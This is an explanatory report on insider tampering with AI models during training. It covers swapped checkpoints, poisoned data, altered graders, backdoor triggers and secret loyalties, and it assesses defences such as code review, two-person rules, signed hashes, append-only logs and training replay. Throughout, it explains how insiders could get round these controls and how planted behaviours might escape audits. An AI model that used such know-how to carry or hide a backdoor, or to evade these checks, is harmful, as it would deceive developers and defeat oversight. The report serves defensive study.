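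A swap is also easier to prove than poisoning, because comparing the hash of the file on the servers with the approved model's hash reveals it. Banerjee recommends signing checkpoints and making this comparison regularly after deployment. No equally simple test exists for a model that learned its hidden behaviour during approved training. A swap lasts only until the company releases its next model, while poisoned data left in storage could affect later models too.

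Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for a company that never checks what its servers are running. A company that does check can prevent swaps much more easily than it can clean trillions of tokens of training data. Forethought's note treats swaps as purely a security problem that machine-learning research cannot solve. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time AI is capable enough for these attacks to be catastrophic.

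### What could one person do alone?

| Change | Extra computing time | Who might manage it alone | What would make a second person necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code or settings | None | An engineer who can change them without approval | A colleague must approve each change |
| Grader or practice tasks | None | The person who maintains it | Another team checks a sample of the scores |
| Unapproved fine-tuning | Probably dozens of chips for a short time | A researcher with access to the weights | Someone else controls which file the company uses next |
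| Direct edit to weights | Little in published experiments on small models | Anyone who can overwrite a checkpoint | Someone else keeps the hashes and checks them |
| Model swap | Enough to make the substitute | Someone who can both alter weights and deploy them | Different people hold those two permissions |

Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle, and an insider with the right permissions may no longer need to be an expert in the technique. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, each editing session cost an average of $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A frontier model would need far more hardware, and the same approach might not work on it. Access is likely to remain the harder part, because AI help does not give anyone permission to overwrite a protected file.

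A state could get around divided permissions by recruiting one person who can alter models and another who can deploy them, but each additional person makes exposure more likely. If each insider had an independent 10% chance of exposing the operation, the risk would be 10% with one insider and 27% with three (1 − 0.9³). The real figures are unknown, and the risks would not be independent if the insiders knew about each other.

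A manager may not need an accomplice, because an engineer who is told to deploy a particular file urgently might do so in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives may also be able to influence the internal reviews meant to restrain them. However, an engineer who follows an unusual order can later tell investigators who gave it.

A backdoor may also require someone to supply the trigger after release. If the model is public, the state's own people could do this as ordinary users. To affect the copies the company uses internally, an insider might have to act again, possibly months after the original tampering. Forethought's note describes an insider who puts the trigger into the company's code or a system prompt, which would be another change that the company could detect.

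## Would code review and two-person rules stop the change?

Requiring a second employee to approve a change can stop an insider, as long as the rule covers that change and that employee understands it. Code review usually covers a company's shared software but often leaves out datasets and experiments. Reviewers also miss a lot. In one experiment, 32 of 33 programmers who hadn't been told to look for security problems overlooked a planted security flaw.

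### From proposal to training run

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) describes how code review normally works. An engineer submits a set of edits and a short description to a review tool, which notifies the reviewers and can show them the old and new versions side by side. The reviewers comment and the engineer revises until the reviewers approve the change or the engineer abandons it. An approved change then joins the shared code and takes effect the next time someone starts a job from that code.

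Training a model involves many changes that need not go through code review. Researchers commonly test ideas by starting jobs from a private copy of the code without asking anyone, because most experiments fail and reviewing them all would waste colleagues' time. Settings such as the learning rate may be in a reviewed file, or the researcher may type them in when starting the job. Datasets are far too large for a review tool. A reviewer might see the line of code that names a dataset, but that line stays the same when someone changes the dataset's contents.

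Software installed on individual machines can also escape review, and ByteDance's engineers say they found the altered file in such software. Review may also fail because nothing forces people to use it, as when someone bypassed xAI's review of Grok's prompt.

Outsiders know little about how much of a company's training work a second person reviews. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers describe their code review policies and say which sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that a second person approve every change to a dataset or data filter and every model release.

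### How often do reviewers notice a flaw?

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people to review the same piece of code online. Most were software engineers, and 65% reviewed code every day. The code contained two planted flaws. It could reveal sensitive information in an error message, and it protected passwords with a method that experts had long considered broken.

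Of the 33 participants given no special instructions, only one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second. Of the 41 told that the researchers were interested in security, 46% found the first flaw and 61% found the second. Two more groups were told the same and also received a security checklist. One group's checklist was written for this code, but neither group did significantly better than the one given the instruction alone.

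Participants who missed a flaw often said that they had been thinking about something else, such as readability, or that they didn't know enough to recognise it. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." An AI company with several controls could have the same problem if the people running each one assume that another will catch any tampering.

AI companies should tell reviewers to look for tampering, since this takes almost no effort. The benefit may be smaller than in the experiment, though, because participants read one short change just after receiving the instruction. An employee who reviews code every day for years without noticing any tampering may stop thinking about it.

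Paul and colleagues studied real code reviews in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers missed one. Reviewers tended to catch problems that were visible within a few lines and to miss those that required them to run the program or understand a larger part of it. The two counts do not give a catch rate, because the researchers found the first group by searching review comments and the second by tracing flaws that people reported later.

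Reviewers were also less likely to catch a flaw when the change touched many directories. Those who had done the most reviews missed more flaws, possibly because experienced people receive more requests and harder ones. Longer reviews were more likely to catch flaws, as were reviews by people who had often reviewed each other's work.

Code reviewers may rarely discuss security. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related reviews, cites a finding that only 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned security.

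Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary software and accidental flaws. Training code could be harder to review. If someone changes how a grader scores answers, the program may still run perfectly, and the effect appears only in what the model learns. Chromium OS reviewers tended to miss similar flaws, whose results nobody can see without running the program. But an edit to a grader may be only a few lines long, which makes it easier to read closely.

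### The University of Minnesota's flawed patches

There is much less evidence about deliberate flaws. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send patches, or small code changes, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each patch was supposed to fix a minor problem while introducing a serious one. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, presents the experiment as proof that this was practical. They write that they pointed out the hidden flaw once a maintainer had confirmed a patch, and that the maintainers agreed to drop the patch in all three cases.

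The dispute became heated in April 2021, when someone else at the university sent a batch of poor patches and maintainers suspected another experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked the community to stop accepting the university's contributions, and Linux's advisory board investigated.

Unlike Wu and Lu, the board concluded in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) that its "patch-review processes worked as intended." According to the report, a maintainer accepted one of the four patches in the experiment, but that patch was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. Maintainers found the other three incorrect, two within hours and the third after six days.

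The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) largely agrees with this account. It adds that review stopped all four patches, which conflicts with the board's finding that the harmless one had entered the kernel.

Jonathan Corbet, one of the board report's ten authors, had been less positive a week earlier in *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), an article for the news site LWN. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, but the planted bug was not always the reason. Rejecting a patch for another reason still protects users from that patch, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch the next planted bug.

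Three patches are too few to establish a catch rate anyway. If maintainers caught only 37% of such patches, they would still catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

The board's check of the university's earlier work is more informative. Developers re-reviewed 435 changes, nearly all of them sent in good faith and already in the kernel. They judged that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing, and found that other people had already fixed another 25. So roughly one in seven had been wrong when maintainers accepted it. That figure leaves out the flawed patches that maintainers rejected, so it isn't a catch rate either.

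Wu and Lu estimated how often maintainers caught a common type of memory error in patches from 2015 to 2020. They divided the number of flawed patches that maintainers blocked by the total number of flawed patches, both blocked and accepted. The catch rate was 56.6% for their baseline group and 19.4% for the kind that was hardest to spot. The true rates are probably lower, because the total leaves out flaws that are still undiscovered. The researchers withdrew the paper in April 2021, but these estimates come from past records and do not depend on the disputed experiment.

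Rates for accidental flaws may not apply to deliberate ones. A kernel developer who commented on Corbet's article as viro (2021) challenged the idea that malicious intent makes a bad patch easier to recognise, and asked for evidence. If he is right, reviewers do no better against an insider than against a careless colleague. They may do worse, because an insider can choose the kind of flaw that reviewers usually miss, so 19.4% seems a better guide than 56.6%.

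Reviewers sometimes stop real attacks. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. The known attempts would not include any that succeeded and stayed hidden.

More experiments like Minnesota's are unlikely, because many people thought it wrong to test volunteers without their consent. An AI company can address that objection by telling its staff that it sometimes submits harmless test changes for review, and then measure how many the reviewers catch.

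### What does a second reviewer add?

If an insider needs to get five disguised changes into the code and a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each one, the chance that all five pass is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If two reviewers must approve every change and they judge it independently, each change has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of passing, and the chance that all five pass falls to 0.49⁵, or about 3%.

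How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent they are. If they approve whatever the first reviewer approved, the chance stays at 0.17. If they copy the first reviewer half the time and otherwise read the change properly, the chance improves by about 0.07.

The 30% is invented. The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Braz and colleagues, and Wu and Lu, reported for accidental or ordinary flaws.

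| Source of the catch rate | Chance of catching one change | All five pass one reviewer | All five pass two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| Braz and colleagues, first flaw, no instruction | 3% | 86% | 74% |
| Same flaw, reviewers told to look for security problems | 46% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Wu and Lu, hardest kind of flaw | 19.4% | 34% | 12% |

To catch the flaw that almost nobody noticed, telling one reviewer what to look for helps far more than adding a second reviewer who has not been told. Evidence from real projects supports this. *SeRe* summarises Thompson and Wagner's comparison of 3,126 open-source projects, which found that projects with thorough reviews had fewer security flaws, while the number of reviewers made little difference. This could be because reviewers rely on one another. But it could also be because projects assign more reviewers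 to riskier code, so the result does not prove that a second reviewer is useless.

The calculation also assumes the insider needs all five changes. If one is enough, and the insider can try five times, the chance that at least one passes a single reviewer is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. With two independent reviewers, it is still about 97%. Wu and Lu make the same point about Linux, where someone whose patch fails review can send a different one.

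How reviewers respond to a rejected change therefore matters as much as how often they catch bad ones. One Linux maintainer assumed a deliberately flawed patch came from a beginner and suggested how to fix it. This was kind and is usually sensible, but it lets a malicious contributor try again. Once maintainers suspected bad intent, they rechecked hundreds of earlier changes, and a search like that could expose an insider who had already succeeded.

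Such suspicion can also fall on innocent people. In a reply to the board's report, the kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) pointed out that nobody at the university had deceived the maintainers in 2021 and asked whether the community owed an apology. Most bad changes at an AI company will be honest mistakes too. A company could record rejected changes to sensitive code and look into repeated ones without treating each as an attack.

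### From nuclear weapons to model weights

The US armed forces developed the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. Missile crews apply the same idea to launches, which require two officers to turn their keys together. Organisations that copy the rule can easily lose the requirement that both people understand the task, and an engineer who approves a change without understanding it hasn't checked it.

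In 2013, the director of the US National Security Agency told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered some of its computer systems, had copied a large number of secret documents and given them to journalists. The rule was meant to stop one person from taking secrets, rather than from altering data.

Google built a version of the two-person rule for software, called Binary Authorization for Borg. Before Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centres, starts a program, an automatic check looks for proof that Google built it from reviewed code. This makes unreviewed code hard to run, though the team responsible for each service sets the exact requirements. If the check covered the data-centre software that Linwei Ding worked on, he would have needed a colleague's approval to change it.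 The check would not have stopped him from reading and copying Google's files, which is what he did.

The two-person rules that AI companies have described mostly cover access to weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that employees needed approval from more than one person to reach the storage that held its weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had tightened control of changes to its systems.

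| Rule | Reading or copying | Changing | Releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency, after 2013 | Yes, for system administrators | Not the main purpose | No |
| Google's Binary Authorization for Borg | No | Code and some settings, but not training data | Yes, for software |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for weights | Yes | Only where a person needs the same access to make the change | Not clear from their announcements |
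| Banerjee and Aarne's proposal | Not its purpose | Datasets and data filters | Yes, for models |

A rule that restricts access to the weights can make theft much harder but still leave tampering easy. During training, the software updates the weights automatically, using its own permissions. An employee who alters the data, the grader or the training code therefore changes the weights without needing access to them. The rule protects better against someone who edits a checkpoint directly or fine-tunes a private copy, because both require that access.

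A two-person rule for releases would make it hard for one person to swap the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that someone independent confirm that the model going into use matches the approved checkpoint, and that the company log who approved the release, what tests it ran and how the model should behave. The rule would not catch poisoned data, because both approvers would be releasing the model that the company meant to release.

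### Collusion, habit, emergencies and executives

Two insiders who work together can approve each other's changes. The company can make this harder by assigning reviewers at random. If one of a team's 20 possible reviewers is an accomplice, an insider who can pick the reviewer will choose the accomplice every time. With random assignment, the chance of getting the accomplice is 5% for one change and about 3 in 10 million for five in a row. Honest reviewers would still miss some of the changes, so random assignment removes only the advantage of having an accomplice.

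Random assignment can separate people who have often reviewed each other's work. In Chromium OS, such people caught more security flaws, presumably because they knew the code and each other's habits. A company could keep the familiar reviewer and add a second from another team for the most sensitive changes, such as those to graders or to the final dataset.

One person may also control two accounts. Wu and Lu sent their patches under two invented names, and North Korea's remote workers have obtained jobs under many false identities. A two-person rule depends on the company knowing who is behind each account, which is a particular concern with remote contractors.

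Routine weakens a two-person rule even when reviewers mean well. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes from the same colleague has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may be under pressure to approve it quickly. If every small edit needs two approvals, people learn to approve without reading. It is probably better to require careful review of a short list of changes than two approvals for every change. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their proposed controls would slow work down, and they expect this to discourage companies from adopting them.

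Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting the data filters among separate teams. This could weaken the second approval, because few people would know any one part well enough to judge a change to it. They warn that this concentrates power in the researchers who have that knowledge.

Emergencies create another gap. An engineer restarting a failed training run at night can't always wait for a colleague, so companies usually allow someone to skip approval and explain later. A review the next morning can still undo a change to ordinary software, but by then a model may have trained on altered data for hours, and the company would have to return to an earlier checkpoint to be sure of removing the effect. Staff may hesitate to discard that much expensive computing time because of a suspicion. An override is safer if it alerts other people immediately and expires automatically.

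Senior executives are the hardest case, because they can often waive the rule. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a chief executive or chief technology officer could give a very capable model a secret loyalty, either from ambition or under outside pressure. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as examples of what powerful people in a company can do when they answer to nobody. None of those cases involved a state or an AI model, but they show that employees will sometimes carry out or tolerate serious wrongdoing when executives support it.

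The nuclear rule has the same limit. It constrains the people who handle the weapons, but a US president can order their use without anyone else's consent. In a company, the second person may work for the first and be afraid to refuse. A second approval is a stronger check if it comes from somebody whose pay and job do not depend on the person asking, such as a security officer who reports to the board. The company could also log every override where executives cannot edit the record, and send the log to the board.

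### Does AI-written code strengthen or weaken review?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne cited figures of 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, but these are out of date. They also mentioned an early sign of the change, when Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025.

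It is less clear how much of this code a person reads before the company uses it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers disclose how much AI-written code goes into their production systems without human review. As AI produces more code, people have less time to review each line, and an insider's change becomes a smaller part of what they check.

AI agents can also let one person satisfy a two-person rule. If an engineer tells an agent to make a change and then approves the agent's work, the review tool may list an author and a reviewer even though only one person was involved. To keep its two-person rule, a company has to count the engineer who gave the instruction as the author and require someone else to approve the change.

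However, AI reviewers can examine every change, including the private experiments and settings that people seldom review, and they can look for security problems every time. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, being told to look for such problems made the biggest difference to human reviewers. *SeRe* reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did better than conventional scanning tools in a study of security review, although its answers were wordy and sometimes inconsistent. Today's models are far more capable, so they would probably do better than GPT-4 did.

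False alarms could still make an AI reviewer hard to use. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a day and one of them is malicious. A reviewer that flags 90% of malicious changes and 1% of honest ones would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right. People would soon start to dismiss the alarms. Conventional tools already have this problem. *SeRe* cites a study in which combining several of them found more flaws, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. The alarms would be more manageable if the company used them to decide which changes a person should read closely, and limited them to the most sensitive parts of the training system.

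The reviewing model also has to be trustworthy. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own mistakes, and an insider who has tampered with it could have compromised both the code and the review. The guide on risk reporting recommends that companies assess any model that helps run their security controls, and report how often their AI monitors catch known bad behaviour and how often they raise false alarms.

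AI models from different developers would be less likely to make the same errors. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees use one company's model to check the work of another company's model. An AI company might not want to show its training code to a competitor's model, but it could run an openly published model on its own machines.

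## Would records of data and checkpoints reveal the change?

A provenance record tracks where data or weights came from and every change to them since. It can show whether the company used the data and code that reviewers approved before training. Such records work well for stored files but less well for training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and a repeated run may not give exactly the same result.

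### From approved data to released weights

The basic tool is a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. SHA-256, a common type, produces a 32-byte code for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A company can compute a dataset's hash when it approves the dataset and again before training, then compare the two.

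This check fails if an insider can replace the stored hash along with the file, so companies also use digital signatures. The signer computes a signature from the hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact hash. Because a large model consists of many files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one list of all their hashes. If someone then changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and editing the list to match would invalidate the signature.

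An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. Each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controlled the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute every later hash, so a separate team should keep a copy of the latest hash. Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting the files themselves after they are saved.

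Together, these tools can form a chain:

1. The data team approves a dataset, signs its hashes and saves the files in write-once storage.
2. The training system computes the hashes again and stops if any of them differ.
3. After each stage, the training system signs a statement that links the data, code and starting weights to the new checkpoint.
4. The release team signs the checkpoint that passed its tests.
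5. The servers check the signature and hashes just before loading the weights, and repeat the check while the model is in use.

Each step adds an entry to the log, and even legitimate changes to the model need one because they also change the hash. For example, when engineers compress a model for release, the new file doesn't match the approved checkpoint, so an insider could present a substitute as the compressed version. To guard against this, the company can have a second team repeat the compression, which takes far less computing than training.

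Hashing takes little computing time. At an assumed one gigabyte a second, one processor would need about 18 minutes to hash the 1.1 terabytes of weights in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. CoSAI suggests splitting very large files and hashing the parts in parallel, so 64 processors could finish in under 20 seconds.

### One dataset, three ways to tamper

Suppose a company approves 1,000 files of example conversations on Monday, signs a list of their hashes, and starts fine-tuning on Thursday. On Tuesday, an engineer adds poisoned examples to one file. On Thursday, that file's hash does not match the signed list, so the training system stops. The company can restore the original file, and the log may show who changed it.

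If the engineer had added the same examples the week before, the company would have approved and signed them with everything else. Every later check would pass, because the files would match the ones the company approved.

If the engineer swaps the finished weights instead of altering the data, the new file's hash will differ from the signed one, so the servers should not load it. The swap can succeed only if the engineer can also sign the new file, change which signatures the servers accept, or turn off the check. People who can alter weights should therefore not control the signing key or the servers' settings.

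A signature does not protect against tampering that happened before signing. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, investigators found that intruders had altered the software while the company's own systems were building it, and SolarWinds then signed the result. An insider could likewise alter a checkpoint before the company signs it. CoSAI warns of a different risk, that attackers can sign malicious files if a key leaks, but it mistakenly gives SolarWinds as an example.

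Keys that last for years are a particular risk because a copy stays useful for as long as the company trusts the key. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead issues certificates that expire quickly and are tied to the identity of a person or system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that checks a model against its signature and the claimed signer's identity. An insider could still sign a bad file with a genuine account, but the signature would identify that account.

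Hash checks might also have shortened the search at ByteDance. Former colleagues say a shared file was corrupted. If the training system had checked that file against a trusted hash at the start of each job, it could have found the mismatch on the first day. The record of trusted hashes would also have to cover the software installed on each machine.

### Who signs models and data?

Many of these ideas come from ordinary software. SLSA, a public framework that grew out of Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, grades how well an organisation protects the process that turns source code into a finished program. Its *Build* track has three levels above zero. Level 1 requires a record of how the program was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the build service to be hardened against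 tampering during the build. Version 1.2 also covers the history of the source code.

Level 2 would have made the XZ Utils attack harder, because a build service working only from the public source code would have left out Jia Tan's extra component. Tan could have added the component to the source instead, but other people could then have seen it.

An AI company could treat a training run like a software build and have the training system, rather than the employee who starts the job, sign the record of the run. But an auditor can't check a large model by simply rebuilding it, as they could with software.

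*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025) presents a common format for signatures on finished models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer wrote it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also built a prototype with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when someone uploads them.

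These signatures mainly protect people who download models. If a company signs a model only when it publishes it, an insider can alter the model between the end of training and the signing. OpenSSF acknowledges that nothing on the public sharing sites shows whether an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to train. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model when training ends and again on publication. NVIDIA's practice shows that large models can feasibly be signed, but not whether the companies behind the leading closed models check signatures on their own servers.

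The main US government guidance on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends signing the original data, having whoever makes a later change sign the new version, and using an append-only, signed database. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the company should abort the run and search the whole database for changes. The guidance also says companies must protect data against insiders from the moment they collect it.

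The guidance sets out good practice rather than legal requirements, and is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, not the few companies that train the largest ones. It also acknowledges that, although curators can hash the original version of a published dataset, web text crawled for pre-training has no such version. The record can start only when the crawler saves a page, so it cannot show whether someone had already planted text there.

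### Why is training harder to verify?

Stored data should stay the same, so any change in its hash is suspicious. Model weights change at every training step, so their hash changes even when nobody has tampered with them. To tell whether a change was legitimate, an auditor has to know what the weights should have become, and the only direct way to find out is to repeat the training computation.

A repeated training run may not match the original, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Different types of chip divide the work differently, so they add numbers in different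 orders. Over thousands of steps, these differences can produce noticeably different models.

Saving a full record of training would make each step easier to check. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that such a record might include the weights before and after each step, the data used, the settings and the random numbers, and they expect this to create major storage problems. If Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on its 20 trillion tokens in steps of 20 million (an invented step size), the run would take a million steps, and saving the weights after each one would require 1.1 million terabytes.

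Other parts of the record are much smaller. A million hashes would take up 32 megabytes, and the training text would take up roughly 80 terabytes at four bytes a token. A company could therefore keep all the data, a hash for every step, and a full checkpoint for, say, every thousandth step. The weights in those checkpoints would take up about 1,100 terabytes, and the other information needed to restart training would add more. An auditor could then repeat any one of the thousand segments between checkpoints without starting from the beginning.

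### Testing a run against its checkpoints

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to check such a record without repeating the whole training run. In its scenario, a company might lie to an outside auditor about the data it used. The company hands over the data it claims to have used, along with its code and checkpoints, and the auditor looks for signs that the checkpoints could not have come from that data.

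The method first uses the hashes of the data to help set the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing even one bit of the data completely changes the order. This makes it much harder to design examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, since nobody knows what the weights will be when the model reaches a given example.

Next, the auditor tests what the model has memorized. For each training example, the auditor subtracts the model's loss on that example from its average loss on text kept out of training. Choi and colleagues found that this difference usually jumps right after the model trains on the example, then gradually falls. If there is no jump for the segment of data supposedly used just before a checkpoint, the model probably did not train on that segment.

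Finally, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and repeats the training for any segment that looks unusual. Call the checkpoint at the start of the segment *W*₀, the recorded one at the end *W*, and the auditor's own result *W′*. The auditor calculates

error = distance(*W′*, *W*) / average of distance(*W′*, *W*₀) and distance(*W*, *W*₀)

and accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit. The limit can't be zero, because an honest repeat may differ slightly.

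The researchers tested this on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested the memory effect on published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and found it was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The tests exposed records that joined two different runs and records that contained made-up checkpoints. They could also flag segments in which training had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The new tests used 1% of the examples and took 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

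Poisoning by an insider is harder for this method to detect. The memory test can show that the model skipped approved data, but not that it trained on extra data, because the auditor does not know which extra examples to try. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the memory test missed it. But the weights had moved unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed the problem.

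A few hundred poisoned documents would make up far less than 5% of a segment in a large run. Choi and colleagues say their method does not detect small additions of data, backdoors planted that way, or small edits to the weights. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training material and nobody can specify the data in advance. The reinforcement learning gap is serious if Banerjee and Aarne are right that insiders matter most in post-training.

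### Exact replay

If a repeated training run matched the original exactly, the auditor would not need to allow for any difference, and even one extra document would normally change the hash. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact matches between three types of NVIDIA chip. They trained ResNet-50, a 23-million-parameter image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

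In this method, the company calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer. This removes most differences between the results from different chips. A few values fall so close to the midpoint between two rounded values that one chip rounds up and another rounds down, so the company logs which way it rounded them and the auditor copies those choices.

Both sides also combine the hashes of their checkpoints in pairs, then combine the results the same way until a single hash represents the whole run. If the two final hashes differ, they compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat until they reach the first mismatched checkpoint. With a million checkpoints, this would take about 20 comparisons.

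Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the compressed rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. If that rate held for 20 trillion tokens, the log would fill roughly 800,000 terabytes, and a larger model would need more. The auditor needed only about 21 of the roughly 92 million rounding choices logged at each GPT-2 step. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that better predictions of which choices matter could shrink the log considerably.

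A company that investigates its own staff may not need the rounding log, because it has the chips it used for the original run. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated training on one type of chip. However, they had not adapted their method to training spread over many machines, which is how companies train large models.

Repeating even a small part of a training run could help reveal poisoned data. Suppose an insider adds 250 poisoned documents at random points in the run after the company has approved the data, and an auditor exactly repeats 1% of the run's segments, chosen at random. The chance that at least one poisoned document falls in those segments is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the insider puts all 250 in one segment, the chance falls to 1%. Auditors should therefore combine random checks with closer attention to the segments an insider would be most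 likely to choose, such as those near the end of training.

Replaying an entire run takes at least as much computing as the run itself. Replaying a short fine-tuning stage takes much less and covers the data that an insider can influence most easily. For reinforcement learning, a company could save the model's attempts and their scores and repeat only the changes to the weights. That would not show whether the scores had been manipulated, so someone would still have to check the grader.

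Other methods would not require an auditor to repeat the training. A company could produce a cryptographic proof that it had followed the agreed training procedure, so nobody would need to trust an auditor. But Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to process one batch of 16 images with a 10-million-parameter model. Their own method took six seconds on a comparable task. Some newer chips can instead run a program in a protected mode and sign a statement of what they ran. This slows training, and an attacker who extracts the signing key from a single chip could forge the statements.

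### Prevention, detection and investigation

| Control | What it can prevent | What it can detect | How it helps investigators later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Overwriting approved files | Nothing by itself | Keeps the originals |
| Hash check before training | Training on files changed since approval | The changed files | Narrows down when the change happened |
| Signature check on servers | A model swap by someone without signing rights | An unapproved file | Identifies the account that signed |
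| Append-only log | Secret edits to the history | Unusual changes, if somebody looks | Shows who changed what, and in which order |
| Replay of training | Nothing, unless it finishes before release | Unrecorded data or altered training software | Finds the first segment that differs |

A check prevents tampering only if a failure stops the job. If the system only sends a warning, a hurried team may carry on, especially when most mismatches turn out to be copying errors. Someone also has to review the logs, as shown by the case of Linwei Ding, whose uploads Google had recorded.

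Good records are most useful once someone already suspects a problem. If a company learns that a contractor was working for a foreign state, it can use them to find every example the contractor wrote, every model trained on those examples, and the last checkpoint saved before the contractor started. Without those records, it might have to discard far more work or guess which models were safe.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every filter and edit applied to a dataset, along with the web address and date of each crawled page. For AI-written text, they recommend recording which model produced each example, so that a company worried about subliminal learning can take extra care with data from models closely related to the one it is training. They also suggest keeping several copies in different places, so that one person cannot destroy the only original.

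Keeping everything forever can conflict with other duties, such as a legal requirement to delete someone's personal data. The company could keep a deleted file's hash to recognise the same file if it turned up again, but investigators could no longer read the training data in the file.

### A perfect record of poisoned data

Even a complete and accurate record shows only that the company trained on the data it approved. If an insider added poisoned data before approval, all the hashes and signatures would be correct, and an exact replay of the training would reproduce the backdoor. Hashes and signatures show that a dataset matches its source, but not whether someone altered it before publication, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ) published in March 2026 with the NSA and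 others. The guidance adds that methods for tracing every change since a dataset's creation are still in development.

Fuller tracing would start the record closer to the person who wrote the data. Insiders would then find it harder to add examples anonymously, and a company could see that an odd group of examples came from one employee or supplier. But somebody would still have to recognise that the examples are harmful, which is difficult with poison such as *Phantom Transfer*. NSA's guidance suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised, which does not cover undiscovered poison.

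Saved data can also help auditors of the finished model by giving them examples to investigate and a way to trace suspicious behaviour to its source. Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's note that research may find that defenders can win only if the company has recorded all its training data. Companies would then have to start building the necessary systems well before the most dangerous attacks became possible, since they cannot record a training run after it has finished.

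## Would tests of the finished model find a planted behaviour?

In a model audit, auditors search a trained model for hidden behaviour. They can question the model, or examine its weights and the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In published tests, auditors have found planted behaviours when nobody had tried hard to hide them, or when the auditors could search the training data. They have done much worse against behaviours designed to escape notice, and have sometimes flagged models that had no planted behaviour.

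### Testing for an unknown trigger

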